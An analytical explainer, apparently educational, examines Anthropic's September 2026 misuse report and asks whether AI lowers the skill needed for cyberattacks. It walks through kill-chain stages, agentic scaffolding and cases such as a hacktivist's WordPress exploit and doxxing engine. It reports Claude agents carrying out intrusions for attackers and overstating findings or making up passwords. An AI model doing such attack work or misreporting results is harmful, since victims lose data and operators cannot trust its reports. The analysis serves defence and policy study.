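# Anthropic's September 2026 claim that AI lowers the skill and resources needed for sophisticated cyberattacks

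## What is the September 2026 report, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Anthropic, an American AI developer, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* on 10 September 2026. The report covers attempts to use the company's Claude models for harm that its Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It follows reports from March, August and November 2025. It covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities without permission by training another model on its answers. In the cyber section (pages 4 to 40 of the PDF), Anthropic argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

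Every cyber case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, Anthropic's ordinary product lines. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cyber and biology. Those safeguards may partly explain why the company found none. Timing may also play a part, since the data rules Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 took effect only on 9 June 2026, well into the period the report covers.

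Anthropic chose the five cases as the most notable and novel activity it had found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. Cases chosen this way can show that something has happened, but not how often.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe a cyberattack as a kill chain, a sequence of stages that runs from finding targets to taking data. The best-known version comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and *CAI Fluency* (2025) gives short definitions of its stages. To illustrate them, suppose an attacker wants to copy the names, addresses and birthdays of 400,000 loyalty-card customers from Fernhill, an invented chain of garden centres, and demand money for not publishing them.

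The attacker starts with reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, and finds out which of Fernhill's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works in the payroll office. Little of this is difficult, but there is a lot of it, and spotting the one neglected server among two hundred takes a researcher who has seen many networks. Next, a malware developer writes the program that will give the attacker remote control of a Fernhill computer, and a systems administrator sets up the servers and web addresses it relies on. If the plan depends on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed, the attacker also needs a vulnerability researcher, and such people are scarce and expensive.

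Next, Fernhill's attacker gets in by phishing, which means tricking people into giving up credentials or access. The attacker sends a payroll clerk a message that leads to a copy of the staff login page. Writing that message requires fluent English and knowledge of what a real payroll notice looks like. When the clerk types in a password, the attacker gains one ordinary account, but must still find a way to keep access if the clerk changes the password.

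That account cannot open the customer database, so the attacker looks for other passwords and permissions within reach and uses them to move from one machine to the next, which is called lateral movement. Traditionally this took an experienced intruder, of the kind companies also hire to test their defences. The intruder has to work out how an unfamiliar network fits together while inside it, and a clumsy step can set off an alarm. At the database, somebody has to find which of several hundred tables hold the customer records. Copying those records out of the victim's systems is called exfiltration. A data engineer is the best person to do that, and the extortion that follows requires a negotiator.

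Real attacks are less orderly than this. One person may have several of these skills, and attackers can skip a stage. For example, most of the break-ins that Anthropic attributes to affiliates of one criminal gang began with credentials that were already compromised, which spared the intruders much of the work of getting in.

Estimates of how an attack's cost divides among its stages rest partly on expert guesswork. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) breaks thirteen past attacks of exceptionally high impact into phases and uses experts' estimates of what each phase would cost, based on a salary of $500,000. Reconnaissance came to about $44,800, or 19 percent of the total, and exploitation (using a flaw to break in) to about $19,300, or 10 percent. If the salary is yearly, that is roughly a month of one expert's time for reconnaissance and two weeks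 for exploitation. Reconnaissance and building the attack tools were very common bottlenecks. In major data breaches, the kind of attack Fernhill faces, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases.

If that is right, a tool that made only one stage easier would leave Fernhill's attacker stuck at the next. Many commentators worry that AI will produce large numbers of exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw). Anthropic agrees that this is a danger but thinks AI's help with every stage of an attack is a greater one.

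### Advice, execution and scaffolding

Attackers can use Claude in quite different ways. One is to ask it for advice as a chatbot, for example by pasting in an error message or asking how a certain kind of database stores its accounts. The attacker still has to run every command, make sense of the result and know what to ask next.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running tools and commands. The model writes a command, a program on the user's side runs it and sends back the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, works this way. With an agent, Fernhill's attacker no longer needs to type the commands and may not fully understand them. The attacker still has to set a goal and judge whether the agent has reached it.

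Scaffolding is the software around an agent that gives its model tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. It can also link several agents, so that one divides up the work and others do the pieces at the same time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a system. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used it against roughly thirty organisations and got into a handful. The group's software broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or checking stolen passwords, and passed them to separate Claude agents. It also tracked progress across sessions and moved the attack from one stage to the next. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source ones, and the custom work was in connecting them to the model.

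Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in that campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Stealing a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the human's. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign took place in autumn 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

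The September 2026 cases span this range. Some actors used Claude in conversation, as an engineering assistant for building malware or phishing kits. Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while a person made each decision about targets. In the most automated operations, groups of agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled monetization. More autonomy does not always mean more damage. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

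### What Anthropic can see, and where its view ends

The agent's loop also explains why an AI company can describe break-ins in such detail. When an agent works inside Fernhill's network, the model writes every command and receives every result or file the agent reads. Anthropic can therefore read the attacker's instructions, including plans that didn't succeed, while investigators who arrive after a theft usually have to reconstruct events from traces on the victim's machines.

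*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used this kind of record to score 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The study covered activity in the Claude.ai chat service, Claude Code and the API, which other software uses to call the model. Claude graded each actor's technical sophistication from the prompts and the use of tools. Some investigations start from other sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists leads from intelligence partners and public sources, as well as from the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff.

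Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that it could see only the use of its own model. The influence section of the September report says that Anthropic's view of influence operations ends once they go live, after which it turns to outside research and public reporting. Similarly, if Fernhill's attacker does some of the work by hand or with another company's model, Anthropic has no direct record of that part. At least one of the main cyber cases did involve other models. GTG-50029, a lone political hacker, had agents vet findings from several of them. Anthropic would also need other sources to learn whether a victim paid or what became of the stolen files. Given the false successes that agents reported in 2025, an agent's claim of success is weak evidence until someone checks it.

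Anthropic's records of how Claude itself is used also have gaps. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026 the company began to keep both for 30 days when a customer uses a Mythos-class model, though it later promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until a new monitoring scheme was ready. The June change left the older agreements in force for the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that appear in the cyber cases. Some attacks show up only as a pattern over many requests, so they are harder to spot without stored records. The problem is worse when the attacker has stolen an API key, a secret code that lets software use a service such as an AI model and bills the key's owner, because the traffic then appears to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Developing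 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* concedes that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

The scheme Anthropic announced there lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for signs of misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, without Anthropic's employees needing to review them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported its public beta on 25 November. The scheme should catch misuse that would otherwise leave no record, but the first people to examine a case may work for the customer rather than Anthropic.

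### Uplift, and the five main cases

Anthropic calls what AI adds to an attack "uplift". It explains the term both as a boost in capability and as the extra harm an actor causes by using AI, and it looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. In the Fernhill example, speed is how long the attacker takes to get from the clerk's password to the stolen database. Scale is how many other retailers the same attacker can rob that week. Depth is the least clearly defined of the three, and seems to mean how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems and data.

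One of the two explanations can be true without the other, because an attacker may gain a great deal of ability and still do little damage. Both also depend on a comparison with what the same people would have managed without Claude. Anthropic has records only of the operation with Claude, so the comparison relies on an estimate, which depends on how skilled the attackers were to begin with.

The cyber section focuses mainly on five threat actors, which are people or groups that carry out or attempt malicious activity. Anthropic labels each with a number after the letters GTG, for Generative Threat Group, its term for a threat actor seen abusing AI. Attribution means identifying who is behind a label, which is a separate and often less certain judgement. Two names from outside Anthropic also recur: Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence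 service, and ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it. A hacktivist is someone who hacks for a political cause.

| Label | Who Anthropic believes it is | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage actor, consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard | Spied on Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone makers |
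| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Stole companies' data and demanded payment |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates | Hunted for unknown software flaws and targeted about fifty organisations |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor | Moved from hotel-booking and financial platforms to AI companies |
| GTG-50029 | A single French-speaking hacktivist | Attacked European political parties, media and think tanks |

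A sixth label, GTG-50021, refers to a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold fake access to Claude and stole the buyers' credentials. The Chinese group that the September 2026 report calls GTG-10002 is apparently the one Anthropic called GTG-1002 in November 2025.

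## What exactly does the report claim, and what would count as evidence?

Anthropic makes its central cyber argument under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which is a claim about skill. But in the first sentence under that heading, Anthropic says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, which is mainly a claim about staff and software. Skill and resources are separate barriers, and either can fall without the other. The skill barrier is the knowledge an attacker must have to carry out an operation. The resource barrier is the people, time, money, software and computing that the operation needs.

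Suppose a veteran intruder, working alone with AI agents, steals the customer database of Fernhill, the invented chain of garden centres, in a weekend. The same job used to take the veteran and four colleagues a month. The resource barrier has fallen a long way, but the skill barrier has not moved, because the veteran already knew how to do all of it. Now suppose a teenager who has never heard of lateral movement spends six months getting an agent to carry out the same theft. The teenager has saved no time, but the skill barrier has clearly fallen. Fernhill loses the same records in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to other companies. The veteran can now rob more of them, and the teenager belongs to a far larger group of people who previously could not have robbed any.

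The skill and resource barriers are easy to confuse in practice, because attackers who lack knowledge have always worked with people who have it. When Claude writes the malware, a gang no longer has to find or pay a developer. Anthropic says campaigns like those of 2026 once required "many skilled operators and specialist knowledge", which covers both barriers. To separate them, an investigator has to find out whether the attackers could have done the work themselves.

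Anthropic also argues that AI gives non-state attackers "the same capabilities previously only accessible to state actors", and even that only intent, not sophistication, still separates the two groups. This claim is harder to define precisely than the claims about skill and labour. Anthropic lists reconnaissance, exploitation, tool development and data processing as the work that set well-resourced operations apart, and an agent can do some of that for anybody. But states have other advantages. After its first break-ins, the Chinese group GTG-1002 apparently handed its access to additional teams for longer operations, which a lone hacker with a good agent cannot do. Anthropic also acknowledges that criminals were breaking into networks and extorting companies before they had AI, so a big theft by a criminal gang does not by itself show that the gang has gained a state's abilities.

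The examples beneath the heading support these claims unevenly. Anthropic cites a hacktivist, some financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator, GTG-20006. The activity of GTG-20006 matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, and few attackers are more sophisticated than Midnight Blizzard. This case can show that a capable group now needs fewer people, but not that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks.

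### The limits Anthropic sets on its own claim

Anthropic qualifies the argument in several places, and some of the qualifications change what the headline can mean. It says that the attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. Two of the groups did find previously unknown software flaws, but a new flaw can belong to a type that defenders have known for decades. So "sophisticated" here must refer mostly to the breadth, speed and coordination of a campaign, which extra labour can increase. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives the same reading in a subheading: "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

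People still made some decisions themselves, from choosing targets to turning data into money. These decisions take few hours but may still be difficult. Someone has to guess which company will pay, notice when an agent has reported a success that never happened, and find a buyer who will not cheat. If doing these things well still takes experience, some of the skill barrier remains even where agents run every command.

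Anthropic adds that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation larger, faster and cheaper to run, but the operation's severity depends on much else. For example, the most autonomous system run by the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 was a fleet of thirteen agents that collected material on a schedule with no human involved, but much of what they collected was public, such as American military web pages and contract notices. A case in which the AI acted almost alone is therefore not necessarily more severe, or better evidence that unskilled people have become dangerous.

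### How the wording grew stronger

Anthropic made this claim about a year before the September 2026 report. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) listed among its main findings that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime". The best evidence for it was GTG-5004, a seller based in Britain who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and this seller charged between $400 and $1,200 for a package. Anthropic's technical analysis found the malware capable, but Anthropic judged that the seller did not appear able to write the encryption or the parts that hide from security software, or to fix problems, without Claude's help.

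That is a direct assessment of an attacker's own skill, which Anthropic judged to be low. But Anthropic inferred this from how the seller used Claude. It described advertisements and a product, but no attack in which a customer had used the product.

Heavy use of AI is poor evidence of low skill. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who also relied heavily on Claude to write malware, but Anthropic credited this person with a strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows. The developer was probably using Claude to save effort, while the other person apparently could not have written the code without it.

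GTG-2002, the first case in the August report, is mainly evidence that AI reduces the labour an attack needs. One criminal used Claude Code to break into networks and steal data, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. But this operator had given Claude a file of preferred methods, covering steps from first connecting to a network to keeping access afterwards. That suggests the operator already knew how to carry out such attacks, although someone without that skill could copy such a file or have an AI write it.

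The November 2025 case extended the argument about labour much further but provided almost no evidence about low-skilled attackers. Anthropic described GTG-1002, whose AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, as a well-resourced and professionally coordinated group. The company concluded from this case that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could now "potentially" carry out large attacks of the same kind. That forecast was reasonable, because other people could connect the same open-source tools to a model, but the case didn't involve any such groups.

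By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped the "potentially". It now says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of actor it investigated. The new cases describe at length what each actor did but seldom what the actor could do beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether any of them were the inexperienced attackers of the forecast. GTG-10007 is a partial exception, and its two undergraduates were not novices. They belonged to a school of computing and communication engineering, and one had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin.

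Anthropic also says in its account of the ShinyHunters affiliates that an operator "may not directly understand each target environment" and leaves the details to the AI. This is closer to a statement about skill, but an expert with agents in twenty networks at once will not understand each of them either.

### Five tests for a case

A reader can ask five questions about each case. How skilled was the attacker before using AI? What would the same attacker have achieved without it? How much of the work did the AI do? Which results have been confirmed? How representative is the case?

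The best evidence of an attacker's earlier skill comes from outside the AI account, such as old malware, forum posts, job history or previous break-ins. Prompts are weaker evidence because they show which tasks the attacker delegated. A vague request for a company's customer records may come from somebody who has no idea how to get them, or from an expert saving effort. Very basic questions are more revealing. Anthropic used simulated prompts to illustrate how North Koreans who held remote programming jobs under false identities depended on Claude. In one, a supposed engineer asks how to check whether a programming language is installed, which a real engineer would have little reason to ask.

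Another problem with rating attackers by their account activity is that the rating may reflect the model's skill rather than the attacker's, if the model suggested the techniques. Guru and colleagues, for example, counted technical sophistication towards the risk score they gave each banned account, which they calculated from its activity on Claude using safety classifiers and threat intelligence.

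Anthropic's evidence is weakest on what the campaigns would have required without AI. Its claim that they "would have required many skilled operators" is an expert judgement. Its investigators have seen many intrusions and probably have a fair idea of how many people such work used to take, so the judgement deserves some weight. But nobody watched the same hacktivist attempt the campaign without Claude, or gave the task to a similar person who had no AI. Comparison with a past campaign of similar size, carried out by a known number of people, would at least give the estimate some support.

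The date in that sentence is also a problem. Anthropic says the campaigns would have needed all those people "even just a year ago", but about a year earlier it had already described GTG-2002 as one person doing a team's work with Claude Code. The sentence makes more sense as a comparison with attackers who had no AI agents. Even those attackers didn't have to learn everything themselves, since a criminal who could not write ransomware could buy or rent it. The uplift from AI is what it adds beyond those alternatives, which may be much less than what it would add for an attacker with no other help.

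Researchers can measure directly how much AI helps by running uplift studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes these as systematic comparisons between people who have an AI model and a relevant baseline, such as people with only the internet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, made such a comparison for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Each participant then had eight hours on an identical copy of a network. The participants with AI scored 65.95 on average and those without it 26.75, but the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI. An investigator who saw a criminal perform that well while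 using Claude would naturally give Claude much of the credit, even though the criminal might have done as well without it.

An AI company is well placed to estimate the AI's share of the work because it has the logs. Anthropic based its figure for GTG-1002 on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations a second, far too fast for a person. However, counting actions doesn't measure their difficulty. An agent's ten thousand password attempts would count for ten thousand times as much as a person's choice of the one company worth attacking. The logs also omit whatever the attackers did without Claude, which may include some of the work of building the scaffolding. Even an accurate high share is evidence about how much labour AI replaced, not how much skill the attackers needed, and the people who supplied the remaining 10 to 20 percent of the effort in that campaign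 were professionals.

Judging whether the attacks succeeded depends partly on the report's exact wording. Anthropic says GTG-10007 "targeted" roughly fifty organisations, but the report describes access or theft at only three. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month, while the operators validated others in their own laboratory. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates "claimed" they could control electric car charging at the homes of an energy company's customers. An agent's report is the weakest evidence of success, followed in increasing strength by an operator's boast, an investigator's check and a victim's confirmation.

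Outside confirmation is the strongest evidence, and Anthropic has some. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on the method GTG-20006 used to attack hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Such a report can confirm that a break-in happened without showing how much Claude contributed.

### Chosen cases and missing totals

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but gives no total to compare them with. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, an article for the security news site The Record, reported that experts had largely applauded the report but pointed out that it lacks broader figures on the scale of the misuse Anthropic detects.

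Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where it does not offer Claude, and the company does not say how many of the bans were for hacking. Even with that number, a reader would still need to know how many of the hackers had any success, and how many of those were unskilled.

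Nobody can tell from the published cases alone how often unskilled people try to rob companies with Claude, how often they succeed, or how much AI helps the average attacker. If one in every thousand who tried this year had succeeded, Anthropic would have a striking case to publish, and that case would read the same if three hundred in every thousand had.

The direction of the error is also uncertain. Choosing dramatic cases probably makes AI look more useful to criminals than it usually is. But Anthropic's files don't include attackers who escaped detection or ran a model on their own computers, and these may include some of the most capable.

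Trends are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that a growing share of the accounts they studied posed a medium or higher risk, but they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about threat reports in general. It appeared in February, before most of the cases in Anthropic's September report came to light, and described it as unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication.

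*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines whether the harm from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms was rising. The researchers thought it likely that AI was reducing the time and skill such attacks take, and that the attacks were becoming more common. But they found no source that sorted breaches in the sector by how far AI was involved, and they declined to classify the trend.

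The chosen cases still have some value as evidence, because the claims need different amounts of proof. The claim that AI has "collapsed" a gap describes attackers in general, so a few selected examples cannot establish it. But one good case, however unusual, is enough to show that sophisticated attacks "no longer require" sophisticated attackers. It would need an attacker whose low skill somebody had established independently, an attack that person could not have managed with the tools and services already on sale, and a result that somebody had checked. Of the cases Anthropic published in 2025, GTG-5004 comes closest on skill, but it involved a seller who made a product, and Anthropic did not show anyone attacking with it.

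## What did a lone hacktivist and small criminal groups do with AI agents?

The hacktivist Anthropic calls GTG-50029 broke into real organisations, unlike the ransomware seller GTG-5004. Anthropic cites the case as evidence that AI is turning low-level hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", a term for well-resourced attackers who usually work for states and stay inside a network for a long time. If this hacktivist really was low-level, the case would provide evidence that the 2025 reports lacked.

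### One hacktivist and 42 targets

In spring 2026 a French speaker used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic does not name the political movement the hacktivist targeted, and Martin noted that it gives no specific motive. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) and Loupia's *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (2026) both placed the victims on the French far right. The name of the hacktivist's main tool, "fafsearch", also suggests far-right targets, since *faf* is French slang for a far-right activist.

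The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which the hacktivist collected with a custom-built scanner. A software framework managed the agents. Some did reconnaissance, from outside a system and after logging in to it. Others reviewed code or checked findings that different AI models had produced. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, reported on what appears to be the same campaign and found that at least one other model, a Chinese one, had helped collect and sort the personal data.

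The hacktivist preferred to break in through a flaw in how the website software WordPress handles re-installation. The flaw, which Anthropic says was previously undocumented, let the hacktivist create an administrator account without a valid password. In a single session with Claude, the hacktivist developed and debugged the exploit and built a private setup for testing it. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites.

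In another theft, which took less ingenuity, the hacktivist had agents repeatedly query a search function that a platform for managing political campaigns had left exposed. The agents copied about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. A competent programmer could probably have done the same with a short script.

The hacktivist then set out to keep long-term access to victims' systems, though hacktivists are better known for defacing websites or knocking them offline. At one victim, the hacktivist planted a hidden backdoor, collected passwords as people entered them, and tampered with the backups so that restoring them would reinfect the system. At a media outlet, the hacktivist added a script to the website that profiled the browsers of thousands of visitors, and searched those visitors for editorial staff whose logins were worth stealing.

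Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. It estimates that they took 12 to 26 gigabytes of database dumps. The stolen material included party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data, and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist prepared an encrypted archive for each victim on a leak site reachable only through anonymity software.

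The people in those files faced a greater risk from fafsearch, a search engine for doxxing, which means exposing individuals' private information. The hacktivist loaded it with tens of millions of rows from the campaign's own thefts and from older breaches, including national health identifiers and justice system data. The software converted identity numbers and phone numbers to a standard form so that it could match the same person across several leaks, and it ranked the results. The hacktivist then put it on the dark web, where users could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

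Anthropic stresses that one person built the whole platform, but very little of that work is hacking. Importing messy data, matching records and ranking search results are ordinary software engineering, and programmers use Claude for them every day. A small team could have built something like fafsearch before AI agents existed. Fafsearch is therefore good evidence that one person can now do the work of several, but little evidence of whether that person could have broken into anything unaided.

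### Which work did the hacktivist do?

Anthropic counts this campaign among its most autonomous cases. The agents scouted targets, read code, checked one another's findings and copied data in bulk. The hacktivist presumably chose the targets and reviewed the results, as people did in the other cases.

It is harder to tell who did the technical work in between. The hacktivist and Claude worked together on the WordPress exploit. Anthropic says only that the hacktivist built the scanner and the backdoor, which could mean writing every line or asking Claude for a finished program.

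The scanner is weak evidence that the hacktivist already knew how to program. If the campaign ran entirely on stolen keys, the hacktivist needed a first key before Claude could help, and may have written the scanner to find it. But the hacktivist could also have found the first key by hand, bought it, or had another company's model write the scanner.

The hacktivist may not have worked alone, either. Paquette attributed the attacks to a single hacker or a single team. Anthropic does not explain how it concluded that one person was responsible, which is harder to establish when an attacker uses other customers' keys than when they use one account. If a team ran the campaign, AI saved less labour than Anthropic suggests, and one member may have been an expert.

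One person could do a lot of damage before AI agents existed. In 2015 a hacktivist called Phineas Fisher, who claimed to work alone, broke into the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team and leaked about 400 gigabytes of its data, far more than GTG-50029 took. Fisher also found a previously unknown flaw to get in, and later described spending two weeks on it. But Fisher was an exceptionally able hacker concentrating on one company, while GTG-50029 pursued dozens of organisations and built a search engine as well. This suggests that AI added more to the breadth of GTG-50029's campaign than to its depth, unless the hacktivist behind it was much less able than Fisher. Anthropic's evidence is not enough to tell whether that was the case.

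### Was the WordPress flaw a new technique?

The campaign exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, but this can be reconciled with Anthropic's statement that no operation in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The flaw was a race condition, which means that a program misbehaves when two operations happen in an unexpected order. Programmers have known about race conditions for decades, and defenders have often seen intruders create rogue administrator accounts. The campaign also didn't depend entirely on the flaw. Anthropic calls the exploit the campaign's signature way in, but reports success with it at at least four of the 14 or more victims.

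Installing every available update would not have protected a WordPress site against this flaw until somebody had reported it and the software's maker had fixed it. Anthropic's emphasis on familiar methods therefore makes the attacks sound a little more preventable than they were.

The flaw matters even more as evidence about skill, because finding one has traditionally taken a specialist. Anthropic says that the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug the exploit, but doesn't say who found the flaw. If the hacktivist found it, he or she was already a capable vulnerability researcher and used Claude to work faster. But it is quite possible that one of the agents reviewing code found it, since agents also found possible zero-days for the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007. In that case, AI supplied the scarcest skill in the campaign. Anthropic may be able to tell from the session logs, and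 the answer would be better evidence about the skill barrier than anything else it has published on the case.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

The label GTG-50014 covers several clusters of criminals, each with its own tools and ways of working. Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were all part of one operation, and suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters.

Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* describes a group that has outlasted the closure of criminal forums, several arrests and the conviction of its founders. Hive Pro's *Brand Hijack in Cybercrime* describes ShinyHunters as a "federated cybercriminal brand" that uses the combined reputations of ShinyHunters and two other groups, Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$. A suspected affiliate could therefore be a veteran of major thefts or a newcomer using a famous name to frighten victims.

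One of them, a French speaker known as frkoo, built a system for finding exposed credentials. Ten rented cloud machines downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps, took them apart, and searched the code for passwords and keys that developers had forgotten to remove. A parallel system collected access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. Verified credentials from the apps went to a Telegram group, sorted into more than a hundred types. Anthropic says that most of the confirmed breaches linked to frkoo began with credentials from these two sources.

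Searching code for forgotten passwords takes little expertise, because free programs that do it existed long before AI agents, and frkoo used one. Running such a program over 1.8 million apps and sorting the results into a usable form takes some engineering. Anthropic does not say how much of that engineering Claude did.

Another affiliate broke into companies to reach their customers' data, and took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider. If Fernhill, the invented chain of garden centres, rented its loyalty-card software from such a provider, a thief who got into the provider could copy Fernhill's customer records without breaking into Fernhill's own network.

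The affiliate also copied a store of over 2,100 sets of access tokens for Microsoft's cloud sign-in service, from the systems of more than 40 companies. An access token proves that somebody has already logged in, so a thief with a valid one may not need a password. The job took about 34 hours, and Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic does not say how many of the tokens were still valid or whether the affiliate used them.

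An attack on a different software provider reached thousands of its customers. The attacker exploited a flaw in the provider's web software, gained greater privileges and then copied the customers' data. Anthropic says Claude helped the attacker find and understand the provider's developer interfaces, create tokens with high privileges, and build tools that could export data from many customers at once.

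In one of these attacks, the attackers took roughly three hours to go from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems. In another, the attackers began copying data in bulk from an enterprise software company within hours of getting in.

The operators stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers. They posted the data on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. They also broke into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say that they copied the records. Meanwhile, frkoo ran a shop for stolen payment cards from a web address that imitated the French national police. The shop's customers could see cardholders' addresses on an interactive map.

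Criminals in this scene could already carry out very large thefts. In 2024 a campaign linked to ShinyHunters used stolen passwords to take data that companies stored with Snowflake, a cloud data provider. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Taking data from 200 customers of one provider is therefore, by itself, within what such criminals could do without AI agents.

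The speed and the small amount of human work are more unusual. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) features the same theft prominently, and its headline is about cost rather than skill. The theft is better evidence that AI lowers the cost of an attack than that it lowers the skill needed, although Anthropic does not say how many people took part or how long a comparable theft used to take.

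### "Vibe hacking" and missing knowledge

Anthropic compares these operators' methods to "vibe hacking", a term it also used in August 2025 for GTG-2002, the lone extortionist who used Claude Code. The phrase plays on "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what software you want without paying much attention to the code. A vibe hacker gives the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or fetching data from a long list of targets. The AI then examines the system, writes and runs scripts, and summarises its findings, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

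In these two cases, Anthropic's remark that such operators may not understand the systems they enter comes closest to showing that attackers used AI for knowledge they lacked. For example, the attacker had Claude explain the software provider's developer interfaces as well as use them.

But this knowledge is mostly about particular systems, which even an experienced intruder has to learn afresh at each company. Before AI agents, that took hours or days, and the intruder might have given up on a system that was too unusual. Anthropic says that AI now makes such environments "trivial to understand", so that an obscure setup no longer protects its owner. This saves an expert time, but it helps a novice more, because it replaces experience that would have taken years to build.

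It is unclear whether the affiliates were experts or novices, because Anthropic gives no example of one asking the kind of beginner's question that exposed the fake North Korean engineers.

The other sign of low skill is frkoo's carelessness. This operator exposed the address of a server used in the thefts, several access tokens for Telegram bots, and a proxy server with its password written into the code. frkoo had searched 1.8 million of other people's apps for that same mistake. frkoo also uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

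This mistake is weak evidence that frkoo was an amateur who needed AI to carry out sophisticated attacks. Professional developers make it often enough for frkoo to have built a criminal business on it. Someone can also be good at breaking in and bad at hiding their tracks, and Anthropic itself describes the operators' security discipline as "mixed". An agent may even have written the careless code without frkoo checking it. That would be evidence about frkoo's habits and the quality of the agent's help, but not much about what frkoo could do alone.

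There is some evidence that the affiliates were not beginners. Anthropic introduces the section by describing "several advanced threat actors" who used AI to speed up crimes they were committing opportunistically. One attacker, who had broken into and extorted two companies, claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Bug bounties are rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws in their software. If the claim is true, both companies thought the attacker's findings were worth paying for, though the attacker may have used AI to find those flaws too.

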